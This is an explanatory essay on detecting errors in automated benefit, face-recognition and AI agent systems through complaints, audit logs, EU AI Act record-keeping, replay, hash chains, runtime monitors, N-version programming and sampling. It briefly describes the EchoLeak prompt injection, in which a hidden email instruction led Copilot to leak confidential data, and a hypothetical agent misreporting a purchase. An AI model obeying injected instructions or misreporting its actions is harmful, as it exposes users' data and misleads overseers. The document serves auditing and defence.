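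The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against the company in December 2023. It alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. The company had not told customers about the technology and had discouraged employees from mentioning it. A customer who is wrongly stopped and doesn't know about the system knows they have stolen nothing, but will probably blame the employee. Their complaint is then recorded as one about a rude shop assistant, separately from complaints about software.

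Employees could often tell that a match was false by comparing the customer with the photograph on the alert. But according to the FTC, Rite Aid had no working procedure for tracking how often matches were false or what staff did as a result, so the company never turned these observations into an error rate.

The FTC said that in under a week the system matched one stored image more than 900 times, in over 130 shops across the country. No single shoplifter could have visited them all, so counting the alerts per image would have shown that some matches were wrong, even without any complaints.

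Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot programme that it had run in a limited number of shops and ended years earlier. It settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The settlement also requires the company to tell people in future when such a system leads it to act against them, and to investigate their complaints.

### The Therac-25 and faults that nobody can reproduce

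Even when a complaint reaches the right person, engineers still have to find the cause. They usually start by trying to reproduce the fault, and without a record they may not know what to repeat.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

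After a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault. AECL guessed that a small switch had failed, redesigned that part and claimed an enormous improvement in safety, but the overdoses continued.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the dose was too low. Such interruptions were common, so she pressed the key to proceed. The machine had already given the patient a huge overdose, and it now fired the beam at the patient again.

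AECL's engineers tested the machine at the hospital but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They said the machine could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, they also told him that the company knew of no other such accidents, although AECL had investigated the one in Hamilton. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, the same message appeared, and another patient received a fatal overdose.

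This time the physicist and the operator stayed with the machine and repeated what she had done until they could bring up the message at will. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished correcting the screen within that time, the software missed the change. An experienced operator typed that fast. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the message until the physicist told him to type faster.

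Strictly, this was a programming fault rather than a specification error, but the difficulty is the same. The operator accurately reported what she saw, but she did not include the timing of her keystrokes, because nobody would think to mention it. A log of keystroke times would have contained this information after the first accident in Tyler. Leveson and Turner recommend that engineers design software from the beginning with audit trails or other ways of getting information about errors.

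MiDAS, by contrast, recorded who moved each case from one stage to the next, and wrote "batch" when the computer did it. An agency witness who had reviewed Mendyk's file said that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the decisive steps were marked "batch" and had followed each other within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without those entries, the court would have had little besides the witness's opinion.

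The authority can easily reproduce the error caused by the misplaced cap in the benefits system if it has kept the household's data and the old version of the program. If a new income figure has overwritten the old one, or the programmers have since changed the formula, a caseworker who recalculates last year's payment is testing a different case.

Language models add chance to this. A model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 200 tries. An engineer who investigates a complaint by asking the question 20 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it:

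1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095

They would need about 600 tries to have a 95% chance of reproducing the error. If they stop at 20, they may well conclude that the user misremembered or made it up.

The model may also have changed in the meantime. Companies can replace the model behind a product, or edit its system prompt, without changing the product's name. During the GPT-4o episode, a user who received a flattering answer on Saturday 26 April and repeated the question for a colleague the following Wednesday would have been testing the restored earlier model. A saved copy of the conversation shows what the chatbot wrote, but it does not normally include the model version, the system prompt or the random choices that produced the answer. For an agent that reads websites or changes files, the environment it worked in will have changed as well.

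### What only the affected person knows

Despite these weaknesses, complaints can contain facts that no log holds. Even if MiDAS stored every wage report, those reports would not show which weeks of the quarter a claimant had worked. The claimant knew this, as well as whether she had moved house, why she had left her job, and whether a wrong number on a form was a mistake or a lie.

The agency acknowledged this in its 2017 announcement. It said that hearings often bring out facts it did not have before, and that in the year to September 2016 administrative law judges reversed or changed its decision in 41% of all the cases they heard, not only fraud cases. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable on the information available at the time, in which case even a perfect log of how the system reached them would have shown no error.

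People also complain about harms that the designers never thought of and that the system has no field to record. The relatives whom Florida's online form left out did not appear in the list of decisions. Officials could learn about them only through a letter, a phone call or a visit to an office.

One complaint can be enough to find other cases with the same error if the organisation can connect it with its records. When a claimant proves that she worked only the first five weeks of a quarter, she explains her own case and also gives the agency reason to search for every other fraud finding in which it spread a quarter's wages over weeks the person may not have worked.

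## What a record must contain, and what the law requires

An authority that learns of one wrong decision can search for others like it only if its records hold the facts those decisions share. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of an agent's run into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (the steps it then takes) and outputs (its final answer and the grading of that answer). The same division works for a benefits program, but nobody grades a benefits decision, so the record must also include the payment, any change a caseworker makes and what happens to the household afterwards.

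### Inputs, versions and settings

A record should contain the input values the system received, not a link to the database they came from. Suppose the benefits program reads a household's income from the tax register on 2 March, and the tax office corrects a typing mistake in that figure on 20 March. A caseworker who follows the link in April finds the corrected income and concludes that the program miscalculated. If the record contains the original figure, the caseworker can see that the program calculated correctly from wrong data.

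An AI agent gets much of its input from tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's past orders. When a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. A developer who reads only the advice might blame the model, but a log of the blocked request points to the database connection.

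Kirgis and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to reconstruct what an agent received, because its instructions come from the task, the scaffold and the company that supplies the model. A scaffold may also shorten a long document before passing it on. If the log holds the full document, a reader may think the model ignored text that it never received. Recording the text as it enters the model avoids this mistake.

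Recording the version of the rules or model, the prompt and the settings helps an investigator find errors that began with a change. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, Grok's maker, xAI, attributed this to a modification of the system prompt. A log that identified only the model would not show that the prompt had changed.

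Their paper recommends that every incident report give the exact version of the model and the system, and that developers keep a change log for each new version, covering the training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffold code. Neither record would help with the misplaced cap if it had been in the program since the first version, because there would be no change to find.

### The steps in between

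Recording intermediate steps matters most when the output looks right. If a program sets the supplement €20 too low and the base amount €20 too high, the total is correct, and only the intermediate amounts reveal the two errors. The family would start to receive the wrong total when its eldest child grew up and the supplement ended.

A statistical model has no steps of this kind that a person could easily follow, but its log can contain its score and the threshold that turned the score into a decision. If a fraud model is supposed to flag claims that score above 0.7, but the log shows that it flagged claims scoring 0.3, someone probably set the threshold wrongly.

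For an agent, the steps include its tool calls and its *reasoning trace*, the text a language model writes while working out what to do. Ezell and colleagues show why investigators need both, using the example of EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but leave out the information needed to explain why it worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

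The two explanations require different repairs, and the reasoning trace and intermediate prompts might show which is right. However, a reasoning trace does not always match the reasoning that produced the answer, so it is weaker evidence than a benefits program's list of steps, which the program writes as it carries out each calculation.

### From the output to the outcome

The output is what the system decides, and the action is what then happens in the world. The benefits program may approve one payment of €1,340, but the payment system, after a broken connection, may send the money twice. A log that ends with the output would show the correct decision but not the second transfer. For agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. This would help if an agent reported ordering one printer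 when the cart held two.

The shop can also keep a log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that logs from the organisation running the agent may better show how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may better show the effects of the tool itself. Comparing the two would also reveal any purchase that appears in only one of them.

If a person overrides the system, the record should contain the old and new values, who made the change and why. Suppose caseworkers have reduced 30 payments to exactly €1,500 over a year, each time for a family with three or more children. Each caseworker has seen one or two such cases, but anyone who lists the overrides will see the pattern.

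*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are insufficient when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, the log entry "approved by caseworker 114" looks the same whether the caseworker studied the file for ten minutes or clicked after two seconds. Distinguishing these cases would require recording what was on the screen and for how long, which would also mean monitoring the caseworker.

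The outcome may come months later, as a successful appeal, a demand for repayment or, in home care, an emergency admission to hospital. It can reveal an error that does not show in any earlier field. In Michigan, the fraud findings followed from the agency's own rules, but few were upheld on appeal. To use such outcomes, an authority needs a case number that links each one to the original entry.

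An appeal body can itself be wrong, so the authority should also record its reasons. Kirgis and colleagues similarly want logs of AI agent tests to include what the grader received, the criteria it applied and its decision, because faulty grading can produce a misleading score even when the agent's behaviour is clear.

### A thin entry and a full entry

The table shows two possible log entries for the same payment to household B.

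| Field | Thin entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case | 2 March, case 48213 | 2 March, 02:14:07, case 48213 |
| Input | | Base amount €1,350, three children, arrears €0 |
| Version | | Program 3.1, rates of January 2026 |
| Step 1 | | Apply cap of €1,500 to €1,350: no change |
| Step 2 | | Add supplement of €240: €1,590 |
| Step 3 | | Add arrears of €0: €1,590 |
| Output | €1,590 | €1,590 |
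| Action | Paid | Bank confirmed €1,590 on 4 March |
| Override | | None |
| Later outcome | | None so far |

An analyst who knows about the cap might question the €1,590 in the thin entry. But if the authority adds arrears from earlier months to the regular payment, the €1,590 could be a lawful €1,500 plus €90 in arrears. If thousands of payments exceed €1,500 every month for this reason, the 500 wrong ones do not stand out.

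The full entry rules this explanation out, because the arrears are zero. An analyst who knows that the cap applies to the total can see from the inputs and the output that the amount is too high. The steps show that this happened because the program applied the cap before it added the supplement. The analyst can then use the number of children to decide where to look for more cases.

A full entry like this takes up about a kilobyte, so 100,000 rule-based decisions a month would need around 100 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Storage costs are therefore not a good reason to leave details out of these logs. Agents cost more to record. A transcript of a million tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, takes up about four megabytes as plain text, so 100,000 such transcripts would fill 400 gigabytes. Screenshots would add far more.

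### Debug files and audit trails

An organisation can also produce a long log that nobody outside the development team can use. *Audit Trails in Voting Machines*, a post on a University of Notre Dame computing laboratory's website, describes how election officials tried to use log files from electronic voting machines as an audit trail and found them essentially useless. The machines recorded events inconsistently, and some of the data was wrong. A reader could not distinguish deck zero on one ballot from deck zero on another. The machines also logged uncommon but expected events with alarming messages such as "Lost deck!"

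The post's guess is that politicians demanded an audit trail, managers asked the programmers for some kind of log file, and the programmers added a few lines to their existing debug file. A *debug file* contains messages that programmers write for themselves while looking for mistakes in their code. If so, the log was itself the result of a specification error, because the programmers were asked for something different from what the politicians wanted.

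An audit trail needs a fixed format that other software can analyse. It must record every essential event, normal or not, and describe the system's essential state completely. A debug file usually doesn't meet these requirements, because its format is improvised, it leaves out normal events and it describes only part of the system's state.

For specification errors, leaving out normal events does the most damage. The program handles the payment to household B as a normal event, so a debug file would probably not include it. The file might describe in detail a household whose postcode the program could not read, but contain nothing about the 500 families who received too much.

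The post also blames poor oversight, since anyone who had asked to see the audit trail during testing would have found the problem before the election. A benefits authority could check whether its records are an audit trail or only a debug file by giving a few entries to an accountant who has never seen the program and asking them to explain how each amount came about.

### Replay and its limits

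If a replay does not reproduce the recorded output, the cause may be a hardware fault or a doctored record, but often the log is just incomplete.

Records often omit the date. Suppose the benefits program works out each child's age from the current date, and the eldest of household B's three children turns 18 in June. An auditor who replays the March decision in September gets a household with two children and a payment of €1,350. The recorded payment of €1,590 then looks like an error, although all three children were under 18 in March. The same problem arises if the program looks up an exchange rate or queries another agency's database again during the replay.

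The old version may also be impossible to run. A program from five years ago may need an operating system that the authority no longer runs, and an AI company may have withdrawn the model. Outsiders also lack the scaffold code and the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest that AI companies give investigators of severe incidents secure access, for instance on the company's premises, to the same model version and software environment as in the incident.

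With a language model, a replay also has to reproduce the random choice of words. Two settings control this: the *temperature*, which determines how often the model picks less likely words, and the *seed*, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a run, and for each one the chance of choosing the same way again is 90%. Without the seed, the chance of repeating the whole run is only about 12%:

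0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Recording the seed helps but does not guarantee the same result. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the last digit. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). When a model runs on many processors, the order can vary with how busy they are. The tiny difference that results can occasionally change which word the model picks, and all the text after that word may then differ too.

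An agent's environment will usually have changed too, and an auditor should not resend a real payment to replay a run. The usual solution is to feed the recorded tool results back to the agent. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls. If it searches for different words at step 12, the log contains no result for that search, and the replay has to stop or continue with an invented result.

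A record is still useful if the replay fails. An auditor can compare €1,590 with the statute without running the program again. Once the authority has moved the cap to the right place, it can run the stored inputs through the corrected program and list every household whose amount changes. This requires good records of the inputs, but not the old program.

### Hash chains

An official who wants to hide a mistake may try to change the record. A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. With a good hash function, changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same code. In a *hash chain*, each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it.

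Real hashes are long, so this example uses a three-digit toy version. You get an entry's hash by multiplying the hash stored in it by 7, adding the payment in euros and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Payment | Stored hash of the previous entry | Calculation | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,340 | 0 | 7 × 0 + 1,340 = 1,340 | 340 |
| 2 | €1,590 | 340 | 7 × 340 + 1,590 = 3,970 | 970 |
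| 3 | €980 | 970 | 7 × 970 + 980 = 7,770 | 770 |

If someone changes the payment in entry 2 to €1,500, its hash becomes 880, but entry 3 still contains 970. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will notice the mismatch. The forger could also change the number in entry 3 to 880, but then the hash of entry 3 becomes 140 instead of 770. Someone with access to the whole log could recalculate every hash up to the latest entry. The authority can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash, here 770, to an outside auditor.

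(The toy function is easy to cheat, because a payment of €2,590 in entry 2 would also give 970. Real hash functions make such substitutes practically impossible to find.)

A hash chain can reveal that an entry was altered, but not that one was never written. If the program never writes an entry for household B, the €980 payment becomes entry 2 and stores the hash 340. The chain is then consistent despite the missing payment. Deleting household B's entry afterwards would break the chain, because the next entry would still store the hash 970. But anyone can remove entries from the end undetected unless an outsider holds a later hash.

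To find payments that never reached the log, the authority has to compare the log with another record, such as the bank's list of transfers. If the bank made 100,000 transfers and the log contains 99,999 entries, one is missing. A hash chain also does not detect entries that were wrong when the system wrote them.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Three of the Act's articles deal with logs.

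Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. The *provider* is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

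Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a benefits authority buys a system and runs it on its own computers, the logs are normally under the authority's control. If the vendor runs the system, the vendor probably has to keep them too.

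Article 12 lists specific content only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. These records would help to find false matches like those at Rite Aid, but not people the system should have recognised and missed, because the log need not include the input data from searches that found no match.

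The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed parts of the Act. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices and machinery.

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it. Neither was final in early June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed both as under development. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in *Artificial intelligence*,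 but lists the German version as a project.

The European standards committee CEN lists May and June 2027 as the publication dates for prEN 18229-1 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave providers about half a year before the first deadline. The wording of these drafts matters because, if the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system meeting it also meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

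### Would a lawful log reveal the misplaced cap?

The Act probably does not cover the benefits program. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The formula min(B, C) + S is such a rule. Many systems that decide benefits may therefore fall outside the Act's logging requirement, however much damage a wrong rule in them can do.

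But suppose the program also uses a trained model to estimate the income of self-employed claimants, and this brings the whole system under the Act. Article 12 then states the purpose of the logs but does not specify which fields they need. According to *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act's requirements, the provider has to decide what to record based on the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

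This makes the log depend on what the provider foresaw. A provider who had thought of the misplaced cap would have corrected it. The risk assessment might instead focus on people who wrongly receive nothing, and the log might then record refusals in detail but only the date and amount of each payment, as in the thin entry.

A regulator could read the Act more strictly and argue that the thin entry is unlawful, because the logs also have to support the provider's monitoring of the system after the sale. If the system's purpose is to pay what the law prescribes, the provider cannot check whether it does so without knowing the base amount, the number of children and the arrears. This argument seems reasonable, but the text of Article 12 does not settle whether it is correct.

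However, the draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (published for comment in May 2026), defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose. The benefits program passes this test with household B because the version placed on the market already had the cap in the wrong place. A log that satisfies the definition would help with a replay, but it need not allow a comparison with the statute.

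CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, defines an error as a discrepancy between a value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". The payment of €1,590 is the specified value but not the true one, so it is an error under only part of this definition. The draft lists several triggers for logging. Household B's case would not set off the triggers for software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks or changes in a model's performance. But users' requests and their outcomes are also triggers, so the payment might still be logged.

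It is less certain what that entry would contain. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, mainly lists details of errors, such as error codes, severity, failed operations and recovery steps, along with times and the components involved. A payment that raises no alarm has no error code or recovery steps, so a provider could follow such a list carefully and still leave out the number of children and the order of the calculation.

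The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The European draft therefore has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. This is sensible, but a field that the authority adds in September will be missing from the records of payments made in March. Recording the inputs and steps of every decision from the start would be safer, at least where an entry is as small as household B's.

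Even if the log is full, none of the three articles requires anyone to compare the payments with an independent calculation.

### Six months and the time it takes to find an error

Keeping logs for six months is long enough for some errors. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update within days. In Arkansas, however, Ethel Jacobs was assessed in February 2016, and the fault in the state's software came to light at her trial in late October, about eight months later. If the state had kept log entries for only six months, it would have deleted those from February in August. The expert could still have recalculated her category from the nurse's answers, but would have had no record of how the software reached its own result.

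Michigan's unemployment agency made automatic fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. If it had deleted each log entry after six months, all the entries would have been gone by the end of February 2016, before the agency reviewed most of the findings. Delays of more than six months still occur with newer systems. An incident involving an AI agent in January 2026 came to light only in August.

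The six months are a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. For a benefits system, it should be at least as long as people have to contest a decision. In Michigan's fraud cases, that can now be three years. If the log is gone after six months, someone who objects in the second year has to argue about a calculation that nobody can inspect.

If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, CEN's draft would require the provider to keep the logs for longer, until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. Months of missing home care would probably count as irreversible, since nobody can provide that care afterwards. An overpayment of €90 probably would not, because the authority can ask for the money back.

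AI companies often keep records for much less than six months. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. An organisation that builds a high-risk system on another company's model therefore cannot rely on that company for its logs.

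Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that developers can extend if an investigation is needed. They also suggest longer storage from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. Extending the period after an incident works for a dramatic failure that someone reports at once, but not for the misplaced cap, because nobody knows there is anything to investigate until the entries are gone.

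Privacy law limits how long an authority can keep complete records. One compromise would be to delete most entries after six months and keep a random 2% for five years. Of the 500 wrong payments each month, about ten would remain, or 120 over a year. An analyst could still see from these that the error exists and when it began. But the authority could no longer work out from its log how much each of the other 490 households had received in error.

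## Checking records against an independent reference

Even the full log entry for household B shows only how the program reached €1,590, so someone has to compare it with an independent reference to see that the amount is wrong. The authority could recalculate every payment, have people review a sample, wait to see what happens to the households, or routinely check all its records against limits set by experts. Each method misses different errors.

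### Recalculation by a second program

The authority feeds the recorded inputs of each decision into a second program and lists the cases where its result differs from the recorded payment. If its programmer worked from the statute, one month's list would contain the 500 large families whose total exceeds the cap. The log has to include every input the calculation needs, which here are the base amount, the number of children and any arrears.

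French researchers have written such a program for housing benefit, and Merigoux (2022) reports how much work it took. They wrote 7,000 lines of code from 106 pages of laws and regulations. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours programming together, and legal research and other programming tasks took another 120 hours. In total, it was one and a half to two months' work for one person. That is very little for a national benefit, although someone also has to update the program whenever the law changes.

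A second program can also reveal choices that nobody knew the first programmers had made. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes a simulation of CRISTAL, the official housing benefit program. The researchers had no access to CRISTAL, so they worked from the wording of the law and met the ministry officials who write it. They identified three kinds of small, unnoticed choices by developers, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. They also found that errors in the published legal texts were not unusual, so a program that follows the law faithfully may reproduce a mistake in it.

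If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how Swedish State Railways ran two programs side by side to control traffic around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red. A railway can stop its trains while engineers look for the fault, but a caseworker would have to settle the difference quickly from the statute because a family may need its money this week.

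If both programs contain the same mistake, they agree and the list stays empty.

### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson's paper is better known for its experiment on how often separately written programs fail together. The experiment tested whether such programs fail independently, as *N-version programming* assumes. In that method, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority result is used. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

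Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more and compared the 241 results from each test with those of a reference program, which had gone through several million tests.

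Most of the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

To estimate how many shared failures would occur by chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the probability that no program fails on a given input, P₀, and that exactly one fails, P₁. If failures are independent, at least two programs fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), on the blog Shape of Code, calculates that this comes to about 127 inputs over a million tests. The observed number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the number expected if failures were independent.

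Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved students from both universities, so having the same teacher could not explain them.

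The experiment started an argument with Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote these critics at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a partisan but detailed source. The critics objected that the programs were small, the testing inadequate and the development process "casual". In their own experiment with six programs, the critics had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

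Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had counted faults, while independence concerns failures, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the critics' specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ. According to Knight and Leveson, a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence. They seem to be right about the statistics, since they could find no test of independence in the critics' papers. It was fair to ask whether a stricter development process would reduce shared failures, but neither side had the data to answer that.

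A second or third version still helps when versions share failures. In the same reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote. If the students' programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply a rate of about 0.000001 for the groups. So voting reduced failures a great deal, but far less than it would have if the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that lives depend on. Commercial aircraft may have to meet a limit of one critical failure in a billion hours, and a single machine would need over 100,000 years to run that long.

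Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
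| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Using agents from different companies did not remove the problem. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, and 87 of them failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a mistake in geometry. They did find a real ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles, although Knight and Leveson had considered the document free of ambiguities that mattered.

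The more important limit for specification errors is that, in both experiments, every programmer, human or AI, worked from the same document, and the researchers judged the results against a program for that document. If the document had been wrong, all the programs could have agreed on the wrong result, and the researchers would have counted it as correct. At the benefits authority, ten programs written from the mistaken design document would all pay household B €1,590. One extra program written from the statute is therefore more useful than nine written from the document. An AI agent could now write one cheaply, but a lawyer should check how it read the unclear passages, because another agent might well read them the same way.

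### Checking one rule on every payment

The authority can also check a single rule without reproducing the whole calculation. *Runtime verification* means automatically checking what a system does against a formally stated property. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report by a European research network, contrasts it with methods that cover every possible behaviour. Runtime verification covers only observed executions, but can give very precise information about them.

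Engineers set it up in three steps, which *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) takes from earlier work. They state the property unambiguously, design a *monitor* that collects and assesses the records, and make the system produce the records the monitor needs. For the benefits program, the property could be:

for every payment r: paid(r) − arrears(r) ≤ cap(r)

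Here paid(r) is the amount sent to the household, arrears(r) is the part owed from earlier months, and cap(r) is the legal maximum for the month of the payment. Household A passes because €1,340 is below the cap of €1,500, while Household B fails because €1,590 is above it. A household that receives €1,590 including €90 in arrears correctly passes.

The monitor outputs a yes or no for each payment. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) describes running a monitor either online, while the system works, or offline, on stored records. Online, the benefits monitor could alert a caseworker before the money reaches the family. Offline, it could check last year's log and list all the overpayments, as long as nobody has deleted the entries.

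A monitor resembles a test oracle, but *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) notes that runtime verification does not involve constructing test inputs. Real claimants supply the inputs, so the monitor checks every affected household without anyone having to choose the right test cases.

The rule and its numbers must both come from outside the program. If the monitor reads the cap from the program's own settings, and someone has entered €1,550 there, both will accept a payment of €1,550. A monitor also can't detect any error that doesn't violate the property it checks, such as a wrongful refusal.

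For some properties, no finite record can show a violation. The authority cannot show that the rule "every appeal eventually gets a decision" has been broken, for example, because an appeal that has waited three years might still get one tomorrow. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) contrasts such properties with those that set a limit on the number of steps. If the rule is that every appeal gets a decision within 90 days, the authority can check it on the ninety-first day. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, show that a monitor can often still check part of a property that it cannot decide completely.

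### Reviewing a random sample

Many errors break no rule that anyone has thought to write down, but people may still recognise them in individual cases. In a sample review, caseworkers draw records at random, work out each decision from the statute and list the recorded decisions they consider wrong. The authority has to decide how many records to draw.

Let p be the share of records that contain an error, s the chance that a reviewer recognises an error in a record, and n the number of records in the sample. Each record then has a chance of p·s of leading to a discovery, and a chance of 1 − p·s of leading to none. The chance that the whole sample leads to none is (1 − p·s)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one error is therefore:

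P = 1 − (1 − p·s)ⁿ

Vets use the same formula to look for disease in herds. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives it with p as the share of infected animals and s as the sensitivity of the test. It assumes that the sample is less than about a tenth of the population and that there are no false alarms. Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p·s)

The table shows the sample the benefits authority needs for a 95% chance of catching the misplaced cap.

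| Records to draw from | Error rate p | Chance of recognition s | Sample size n |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 0.5% | 100% | 598 |
| All households | 0.5% | 60% | 998 |
| Households with three or more children | 10% | 100% | 29 |
| Households with three or more children | 10% | 60% | 49 |

If a careful review takes 20 minutes, checking 598 records takes about 200 hours, while checking 29 takes less than ten hours. But the authority can draw the smaller sample only if the log includes the number of children.

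An authority that makes more decisions needs to check hardly any more records. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US animal and plant health agency APHIS, gives the example of a disease that affects 10% of animals and a test that detects 86% of infections. A vet needs to test 33 animals, whether there are 1,000 or 100,000. Similarly, if the error rate is the same, about 600 records are enough for an authority that makes 100,000 decisions a month and for one that makes ten million.

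Before anyone suspects the cap, the authority has no particular reason to look at large families. It can still divide all households into 20 groups by type and review 29 from each, for a total of 580 reviews. This gives a 95% chance of finding an error that affects a tenth of any one group. If the error is instead spread evenly over all households at a rate of 0.5%, the chance is still 94%. Grouping therefore barely reduces the chance of finding an evenly spread error, and it helps a great deal when the error is concentrated in households that match one of the groups. Sergeant also gives formulas for drawing more of the sample from groups at higher risk.

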